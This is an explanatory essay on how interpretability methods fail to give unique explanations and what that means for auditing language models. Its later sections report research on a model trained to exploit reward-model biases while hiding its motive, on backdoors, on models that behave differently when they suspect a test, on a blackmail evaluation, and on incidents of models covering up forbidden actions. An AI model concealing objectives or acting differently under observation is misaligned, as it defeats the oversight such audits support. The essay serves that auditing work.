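An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one of its kind that fits the evidence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a tiny network whose circuit isn't identifiable from its outputs. Two neurons, A and B, each copy an input X that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. A proposed circuit keeps some neurons and holds the others at 0.

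| Test | Whole network | Circuit with A | Circuit with B | Circuit with A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 1, A set to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 0, A set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

All three circuits reproduce the network's ordinary outputs. Preferring the smallest circuit eliminates the only complete one and leaves a tie between A and B. No general preference can break the tie, because swapping the two neurons leaves the network unchanged. The two interventions on A settle the question, because each rules out one of the small circuits.

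The small circuits conflict only if a researcher presents one of them as the whole mechanism. The claims "A is sufficient" and "B is sufficient" are both true, and together they describe the redundancy. If researchers have only the ordinary outputs, the paper recommends reporting every circuit that fits instead of picking one.

Redundancy can quickly multiply the number of minimal circuits. If a computation has ten steps, each with two interchangeable parts, choosing one part for each step gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible minimal circuits. Parallel paths have a similar effect. In the earlier example with three paths and a threshold, any two paths were enough, so there were three minimal circuits. If a model needs any 20 of 30 equally strong heuristics, it has about 30 million minimal circuits.

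The paper calls this overdetermination, where several pathways are each sufficient for the behaviour. It distinguishes this from underspecification, where many explanations fit the data because researchers allow too wide a range of them. Researchers can address overdetermination with more targeted interventions and underspecification by narrowing the range of explanations they allow.

### Counting the explanations of small networks

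In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations that fit networks small enough to search thoroughly. One network computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several algorithms can do this. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that the two inputs aren't both 1. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

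The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. A test of every possible circuit found 85 that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. On average, each circuit's neurons could be labelled as logic gates in about 536 ways consistent with the circuit's activity, which makes 45,543 explanations in total.

They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that behave like each algorithm's steps. They tested each match with interchange interventions, a form of activation patching. For example, certain neurons might seem to hold the answer to "is at least one input 1?" The researcher runs the network on the inputs 0 and 0, saves those neurons' activity, and inserts it while the network processes 1 and 0. Under the algorithm, the output should change from 1 to 0. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network's output matches the algorithm's.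 They found 159 matches with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

The number of explanations rose steeply with network size. The median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five, and the median number of perfect matches to algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one labelled circuit, and fewer than 2 percent had exactly one perfect match.

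Some of these explanations conflict less than the totals suggest. The circuits had to reproduce the network's outputs but didn't have to pass a completeness test, so some may simply be larger versions of others, just as the circuit with A and B is a larger version of the circuit with A. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from added noise, so there are few chances to tell one gate from another. But the 159 matches had passed intervention tests, so passing these tests doesn't guarantee that an explanation is unique.

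Méloux and colleagues saw the same problem in a larger network they trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s. They searched only its last few small layers and found 3,209 valid circuits.

### Maps that can fit almost any algorithm

Matching an algorithm's steps to a network's activity is part of causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more detailed one. The researcher needs a map between the activity and the algorithm's variables. A simple map might assign each variable to one neuron or direction, while a more flexible one can combine the activity in any way.

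A flexible enough map can fit almost any algorithm. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues that causal abstraction can produce explanations even for random networks. Suppose that every input produces different activity and that the network's later layers can produce every answer. A very flexible map can then compute the input from the activity, run the algorithm, and output new activity that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. Interchange accuracy is perfect even though the map did the computation.

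Flexible probes have a similar weakness, since they can learn a task themselves. Restricting the map to directions makes this much harder, but it also rules out a correct explanation if the model stores a variable in some other form. Interchange accuracy is therefore evidence for an algorithm only to the extent that the restrictions on the map are justified.

### Dictionaries that change between runs

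Sparse autoencoders allow a more direct test of consistency, because researchers can train one several times on the same model. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the usual training objective, which in its basic form is

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

Here x is the model's activity and x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it. The list f contains the features' activations, and S(f) is larger when more features are active or when their activations are stronger. The number λ sets how much sparsity matters relative to accurate reconstruction. One common design, TopK, instead keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features.

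This objective can favour combined features over the ones the model uses, as in the earlier example of coloured shapes. Suppose a model represents *blue* as (1, 0) and *square* as (0, 1), so a blue square gives (1, 1). A dictionary with both features reconstructs (1, 1) exactly using two activations of 1. A dictionary with a single *blue square* feature, in the direction (0.71, 0.71), does so with one activation of 1.41. If S is the sum of the activations, the combined feature has the lower penalty, 1.41 instead of 2.

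Leask and colleagues compared autoencoder dictionaries for GPT-2 small with between 768 and 98,304 features. They added features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. Some features reduced the error because they carried information the smaller dictionary had missed, and others increased it because they repeated information it already had. They also trained a second autoencoder on the features of the first. It split a feature for Einstein into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", so some features in large dictionaries weren't basic units. Two dictionaries can differ harmlessly when one has an Einstein feature and the other has its parts, but an explanation can be wrong if its dictionary is missing a feature.

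Changing only an autoencoder's random starting weights also changes the dictionary it learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders with about 33,000 features each on one MLP of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order. They paired features across the two autoencoders to make the pairs as similar as possible. A feature counted as shared if its partner was similar both in the activity that triggers it and in what it adds to the reconstruction. Only 42 percent of the features were shared. For larger dictionaries trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 percent.

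After nine runs, about 35 percent of a typical dictionary's features had appeared in no other run. Many unshared features still had clear meanings. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A feature's absence from one dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the concept.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that some features recur across training runs much more reliably than others. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. About 52 percent of features reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs, while 10 percent reappeared in at most 5 percent. These figures aren't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, partly because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only what the features add to the reconstruction.

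Removing unstable features did much less damage than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many to allow for their being active less often. The unstable features from different runs also lay in much the same low-dimensional region of the activity. Two dictionaries can describe the same information but share few features, just as two people can describe positions on the same floor with different axes, one measuring from the walls and the other using compass directions. This is a good explanation for some of the instability, though the team doesn't claim that it explains every unstable feature.

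Agreement also depends on the autoencoder's design, but no design is always the most consistent. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU autoencoders with a penalty on total activation agreed more than TopK ones. In the later study, only 0.3 percent of the ReLU features were unstable, compared with 9.8 percent for TopK with a similar number of active features. However, the ReLU dictionary accounted for less of the variation in the activity, 83 percent compared with 89 percent for TopK. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports the reverse ranking in an image model, with consistency scores of 0.90 for TopK and 0.79 for ReLU.

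Sparse autoencoders can reconstruct a model's activations well without learning reproducible features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. After 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but only 2 percent of the features matched under a strict test. After 50 million, 29 percent did. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues) argues that researchers should report agreement between runs as routinely as they report reconstruction and sparsity.

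Even features that point in nearly the same direction may not have the same effect on the output. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore recommends also reporting how many matched pairs pass a test that compares how the output changes when researchers edit each feature. This comes closer to separating harmless differences between analyses from conflicts.

With a single dictionary, a small change to the prompt can also change which features are active on the same noun. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) compared prompts such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel". Adding one to five adjectives typically switched off between 20 and 60 percent of the features that had been active on the noun. If features worked like items in a bag, adding "yellow" should have added features and left those for the shovel active.

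Some of this loss comes from looking at only one layer. In the middle layers, roughly 60 percent of the lost features had been active earlier in the model's computation. Most of those were near their activation threshold on the noun, not strongly suppressed. The model may still have the information, or it may represent a yellow shovel differently from a shovel. In either case, the features active on one prompt are a poor guide to those active on a closely related one.

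### Explanations of random networks

Agreement between analyses would mean little if they could all find the same pattern in a network that had learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. They used a standard analysis to test many small regions of its brain, without correcting for the number of tests, and found some whose signals seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. With 1,000 independent tests and a 5 percent threshold, about 50 will look significant by chance.

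The paper lists similar results for probes, sparse autoencoders, circuits and causal abstraction, all of which can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers should state which questions the explanation must answer, which kinds of explanation they allow and how they measure errors. They should then report how uncertain the result is and compare it with explanations of suitable alternative networks, such as copies with random weights. The comparison gives a p-value:

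p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

If none of 100 random networks scores as well as the trained one, p is about 0.01. If 12 do, it is about 0.13.

The paper applied this test to BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. Probes at every layer distinguished positive film reviews from negative ones much better than guessing would, but no layer did significantly better than the corresponding layers of 100 randomized copies. When the probes identified parts of speech instead, only the middle layers did significantly better than the randomized ones. The test measures what the trained network adds, so the other layers may still contain the information, since much of it is already present in the words and survives random processing.

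Comparing runs can also reveal when a convincing explanation describes nothing the model learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable across runs, but automatic explanations of the features could still score well. A convincing description of a feature is therefore stronger evidence when the feature also reappears across runs.

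Comparisons with random networks help eliminate false explanations, but they don't help researchers choose among several true ones. In the network with neurons A and B, each neuron is sufficient to produce the output, so a comparison with random networks gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

### What interventions and predictions can settle

One reply to these results is that better experiments will narrow the choice. The paper on dead salmons supports this with a simple proof that if at least one allowed explanation answers every question exactly, asking more questions can eliminate candidate explanations but never add any. But the questions have to concern the inside of the model because, as *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* points out, different mechanisms can agree on every intervention that changes only observable variables.

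Choosing which interventions to try is difficult. A redundant path may work only in certain contexts, so a researcher who tests the wrong prompts will miss it. An intervention can also activate a path that is normally dormant. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute about this problem. Makelov and colleagues argued that explanations based on such interventions misrepresent the model's mechanism, and Wu and colleagues replied that the explanations still help people predict and control the model. Both can be right, because a part that can control an answer needn't be the part that normally produces it.

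Testing predictions on new cases helps guard against explanations that researchers have adjusted to fit the old cases. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, stored its predictions and scoring rules before training the networks that would test them. This makes a successful prediction more convincing, but it can't distinguish between explanations that lead to the same predictions. For example, the circuits with A and B would pass any test based only on the network's ordinary outputs.

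Méloux and colleagues also question whether an explanation has to be unique. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but give the same predictions. Similarly, either small circuit is enough to predict the network's output. But stopping the network from producing a 1 requires knowing about both neurons, because removing only one has no effect.

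### Would economical models be easier to explain?

Removing neuron B from that network would leave one minimal circuit, so storing information once should make some explanations easier to identify. Méloux and colleagues found indirect evidence for this when they trained networks of a fixed size to compute between one and six logic gates at once. The number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose to four, then didn't change significantly. Perhaps networks that compute more gates have less room for redundant paths, but the team didn't measure redundancy. However, Howe and Wingate's models kept partly separate representations of the same text even when these competed for space, so limited space doesn't always lead a network to merge its copies.

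In 2025 Gao and colleagues limited connections directly by training transformers in which most weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. This reduces the number of possible circuits, since a network with 30 connections has about a billion subsets of connections, while one with 10 has 1,024. But sparse weights don't guarantee economical storage. The network with A and B has only four connections, two into the neurons and two out of them, yet it has two minimal circuits. A limit of two connections would leave room for only one copy, but a limit of four would allow both. A good test would be to train sparse and dense networks on the same task and count the circuits that remain valid after the same interventions.

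Even a perfectly economical model might not have a unique description. Gerasimov and colleagues created artificial activity from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run. They also found the region containing the 20, but a feature they learned there had about a 25 percent chance of reappearing in another run. The runs disagreed because the plane could be divided up in many ways, not because of redundancy, since each of the 20 features appeared only once in the original list.

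## How storage affects an audit

An audit investigates what knowledge and goals a model has, including hidden ones. An auditor may want to show that a model has some dangerous knowledge, that it lacks the knowledge, or that its developers have removed it. One convincing find is enough to show that the knowledge is present, but to show that it is absent or has been removed, the auditor has to rule out every place where it could be stored.

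Redundancy makes a dangerous fact easier to detect in a model and harder to remove. Suppose an auditor finds each copy of the fact with probability 0.8, independently of the others. If the model stores one copy, the chances of detecting the fact and of finding every copy are both 80 percent. If it stores five, the chance of finding at least one rises to 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97 percent, but the chance of finding all five, which removal requires, falls to 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent.

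Redundancy also makes a failed search stronger evidence that the model lacks the fact. Suppose the auditor starts with even odds that the model has the fact, and never mistakes anything else for it. After a search finds nothing, the chance that the model has the fact is 17 percent if it would store the fact once, and 0.03 percent if it would store it five times.

These figures change if whatever hides one copy also hides the others.

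| Copies and failures | At least one found | All found | Chance the fact is there if the auditor finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 80% | 80% | 17% |
| Five copies, independent failures | 99.97% | 33% | 0.03% |
| Five copies, partly shared failures | 90% | 50% | 9% |
| Five copies, fully shared failures | 80% | 80% | 17% |

In the row with partly shared failures, the auditor's method misses every copy 10 percent of the time and otherwise finds each one with probability 0.89, so the chance of finding any given copy is still 0.8. Shared failures are likely in practice. A linear probe misses every copy stored in a form it can't decode, and a set of English prompts misses whatever the model retrieves only when prompted in Hindi.

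Searching again with the same method adds nothing if the method misses the same copies each time, so an auditor does better to switch methods. If the two searches fail independently, the second raises the chance of having found all five copies from 33 to 82 percent.

The odds reverse if each of the five parts holds only some of the fact and the model needs all of them. Disabling any one part then removes the fact, so the auditor succeeds in removing it 99.97 percent of the time. But if the auditor has to see all five parts to recognize the fact, the auditor detects it only 33 percent of the time.

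Economical storage has its own risks. If a model used one mechanism to deceive people in every language and setting, a monitor on that mechanism would detect the deception in all of them, but an auditor who didn't find the mechanism would miss all of it. Removing the mechanism could also impair useful abilities. For example, a mechanism that tracks what other people believe might help a model explain a joke as well as deceive a user.

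### A hidden objective with 47 symptoms

To measure how well an audit works, researchers need a model whose secret they already know. Anthropic reports on its *Alignment Science Blog* that its pre-release auditing can catch a model trained for overt sabotage. In 2025, Marks and colleagues built a harder test, a model that conceals its aim.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited a version of that model based on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its training text included documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate or lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and conceal why.

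The model could have learned 47 separate habits or a general rule to do whatever reward models score highly. The five biases left out of the further training provide a test, because we would expect the model to act on them only if it had learned the general rule.

An auditor could succeed only by establishing that the model knew its odd behaviour exploited errors in reward models. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that auditing agents (language models that run investigations themselves) succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the invented documents but failed with one trained without them. In the newer audit, an autoencoder trained on general text had features for individual biases, including chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them, so an auditor could detect many of the biases and still miss their common cause.

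### Reading activity as text

The natural language autoencoder did better at finding the cause. Its verbalizer, the copy of the model that describes an activation vector h, writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. Its reconstructor, the copy that rebuilds the vector, sees only that description. Training minimizes the average of

‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the rebuilt vector. Nothing in this formula requires the description to be readable or true. To keep it readable, the team first trained both parts on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and then penalized the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting point. The finished autoencoders accounted for 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations, so a description can leave out a good deal.

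In the benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as the auditor. It could question the target model and, in some runs, use the autoencoders or search the training data. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read descriptions of the model's activity during the answer and found phrases such as "known reward model biases". According to the website Noqta (2026), agents with the new tool identified the hidden motivation 12 to 15 percent of the time, compared with under 3 percent for the baselines.

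This is a large improvement, but most audits still failed. If runs were independent, an auditor would need 15 to 19 of them for a 90 percent chance of at least one success. Runs that use the same tool probably share some failures, so the real number may be higher. Someone would also have to recognize the correct report among the wrong ones.

The tool helped the agents connect a behaviour to its cause, which is enough to show that the objective exists, but it didn't significantly increase the number of individual biases they found. To remove all 47 behaviours, someone would need to find every one or show that disabling the common cause stops them.

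The result also depended on which layer the team examined. An autoencoder trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint produced descriptions that mentioned reward-model bias. With an autoencoder trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through, the descriptions mentioned particular biases but not the general idea. Finding no sign of the objective at the later layer would therefore have been poor evidence that the model lacked it.

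The verbalizer starts as a copy of the model, so it begins with the model's knowledge of the invented study. When it names the study, the information may come from the activation or from the verbalizer's own weights. Either source is evidence that the original model knew about the study, since the autoencoder's training text didn't include it. But only information in the activation helps show whether the model was using that knowledge when it wrote the recipe.

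### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

One question in Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 was whether the model suspected it was being tested, since a model that recognizes a test may behave better than in ordinary use. The team picked 50 random tokens from each response, generated a description of each token, and counted the response as test-aware if any description referred to an evaluation.

By this measure, awareness of being tested exceeded 5 percent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned it in writing. Anthropic reports 26 percent for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and less than 1 percent for conversations with real users. Nobody can observe the model's belief directly, so the team checked whether the measure changed as expected. It rose when they steered the model towards thinking it was in a test, and it tended to fall when they made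 the test prompts more realistic.

The measure can also miss awareness that the model states openly. In a test of whether Claude would blackmail an engineer, the written responses revealed awareness more often than the descriptions did. The responses were thousands of tokens long, and only a small part of them revealed it. A sample of 50 tokens has about a 40 percent chance of including one that reveals awareness if 1 percent of the tokens do, and over a 99 percent chance if 10 percent do. Awareness is therefore easier to detect when more tokens reveal it, even if a single set of weights produced every instance.

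Repetition also helps separate true descriptions from false ones. The verbalizer often invents details, such as a source that a text about Korean historical records didn't mention. Claims that recurred across several tokens were more likely to be true. But neighbouring tokens share much of their information and the same verbalizer describes them all, so ten matching descriptions are weaker evidence than ten independent ones.

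The team therefore used other methods to check important findings. In one case, Claude was given an arithmetic problem and a tool rigged to return 492 instead of 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on its own result. A separate analysis, which traced the effects of autoencoder features, also found that the earlier answer had more influence than the tool's.

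Information that is easy to read in one place can be hard to change there. While Claude was writing a rhyming couplet, descriptions of its activity at the end of the first line showed that it planned to end the second with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description to refer to a mouse, turned the edit into a vector and added it to the model's activity at that token. This produced the intended kind of rhyme only about half the time. They suggest that the plan may be spread across several tokens or have more influence at another layer, though imperfect reconstruction could also explain the failures.

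### What the Jacobian lens leaves out

The Jacobian lens, which Shone and Dunlap used to translate neurons' outputs into concepts, also turns activity into words but needs no second language model. Anthropic researchers introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer ℓ, they averaged the effect of a small change in the residual stream h on the final layer over 1,000 prompts:

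J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Multiplying an activation by J, and then by the matrix that converts the final residual stream into logits, gives every token in the vocabulary a score. A high score for "spider" means that the activation tends to make the model say "spider" now or later. When Claude completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. Replacing the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

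The researchers call the activity they can build from a few of these word directions, usually no more than 25, the J-space. It never accounted for more than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity, and for a typical concept, 6 to 7 percent of the variation was inside it. Yet this small part had most of the influence on what the model could report. When the researchers asked Claude to think of something and name it, swapping the part inside the J-space brought the substitute into the top five answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they swapped the part outside, scaled to the same size.

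Questions with an unspoken intermediate step gave a similar result. Swapping the part of the concept inside the J-space changed the answer as intended in 61 percent of trials, compared with 28 percent for the part outside. When the researchers held the concept's J-space activity at its original level, the success rate for the outside part fell to 6 percent, so most of its influence had passed through the J-space at later layers. Erasing a concept from the J-space at one layer may therefore not last if later layers can rebuild it from what remains outside, much as other parts of a model can compensate for the loss of an attention head.

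Claude also uses the part outside the J-space. In another experiment, the team replaced the lens direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while Claude read Spanish passages. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, Claude named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could detect a French sentence inserted into the text.

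*J-Space*, an article on Hugging Face, interprets this to mean that the model has at least two routes for using the same fact and that the intervention disrupts only one. The weights need not store the information twice, because one mechanism could identify the language and pass the result to both routes.

A simpler task shows that an auditor can't assume a model lacks information just because the lens doesn't show it. Claude continued passages whose lines were all about the same width and broke its own lines at roughly the right place. This required keeping track of length, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked for the number of characters in a line, numbers did appear, and changing the directions for those numbers changed Claude's answer. Changing the same directions had no effect on where Claude broke its lines.

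The lens is therefore better at finding plans that a model reasons about than habits it carries out automatically. It showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in one trained to write malicious code. If a harmful behaviour became as automatic as breaking lines, the lens might show nothing.

A concept missing from the original lens may appear in the improved version by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, which shows the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. This matters more to an auditor than whether the J-space resembles the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists propose for the brain. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* also regards the discovery of the J-space as significant whether or not the analogy holds.

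The lens and a natural language autoencoder don't fail independently, because both express activity in words and a model may hold information it can't put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger activates. The model may be unable to name the trigger even when methods that examine its mechanisms can detect it.

### Looking for changes in neurons

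Checking a model's neurons depends less on what the model can express. In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. They did this for models with backdoors, models that had become broadly harmful after narrow training, and models that had picked up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours.

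Some of their auditing methods examine the model's weights. This is useful for finding backdoors, because a backdoor that stays inactive until triggered leaves little to find in the model's activity on ordinary prompts. Fine-tuning also reused functions that neurons had acquired in earlier training, so descriptions of the original neurons can help explain the new behaviour.

However, comparing the original model with the fine-tuned version may not reveal a harmful behaviour that the original already had. The comparison also requires access to both models, which an outside auditor may not have.

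Shone and Dunlap also used individual neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. However, the neurons need no labels. Developers can train a classifier for a danger they know about, but an auditor looking for an unknown behaviour has no examples to train one on.

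### Knowledge hidden and knowledge removed

Removal is the hardest of these claims to verify. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026) contrasts language models with databases, where deletion is explicit. European Union data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, but a model has no single record to delete. Developers may also want to remove knowledge that could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Unlearning methods try to remove selected knowledge while preserving a model's other abilities.

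Shone and Dunlap examined publicly available models that developers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A low score on a test of that knowledge shows that the model doesn't give the answers under the test's conditions, but the information may still be in its weights.

Unlearning can make a model fail a test for a fact without removing the fact, whether the model stored one copy or several. If it stored several, unlearning might disable only the copies that the test uses. If it stored one, unlearning might block the route from that copy to the answer, as some knowledge edits override an old fact but leave it in place.

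Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, identified vectors associated with hundreds of concepts in the weights of two open models. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors and mostly suppressed their use while the model ran. Ablating the vectors directly removed the associated knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to adversarial prompts.

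This suggests that some knowledge depends on a part of a model small enough for developers to remove. The result may not extend to every fact, since Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. A vector associated with a concept may also contribute to many facts about it, so removing the vector could have a large effect even if each fact has other sources.

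*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) also alters the weights. Its method splits the vectors in a model's MLPs into interpretable features, identifies those related to a concept and removes them. In tests on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, it reduced accuracy on the chosen concept to as low as 7.7 percent. This was only modestly better than earlier methods, but it improved on them by up to 31 percent in preserving other knowledge and up to 38 percent in robustness. The robustness result is more relevant to whether the knowledge was removed, because a method that only hides knowledge can also produce low accuracy.

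Another option is to make the knowledge easier to remove during training. Anthropic has published research on confining dangerous knowledge to certain parameters so that developers can delete those parameters later. If this works, developers don't have to search the whole model for copies. An audit would still have to check that no useful part of the knowledge had ended up elsewhere in the model.

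### From complete accounts to monitoring

A complete account of a model's mechanisms would make it much easier to show that something is absent or gone. In explaining the Anthropic team's change in priorities in December 2026, Lindsey acknowledged that such an account has been hard to produce. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* had described the Google DeepMind team's own move away from ambitious reverse engineering. Cammarata's work on neurons supports a more hopeful view, although readable neurons can still be redundant.

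Lindsey's reasons include a growing need to investigate incidents in which models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Written reasoning may also become less useful as evidence. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

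Tools that translate activity into text can help fill this gap, and Anthropic already uses them in monitors for deployed models. But the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be its main safeguard.
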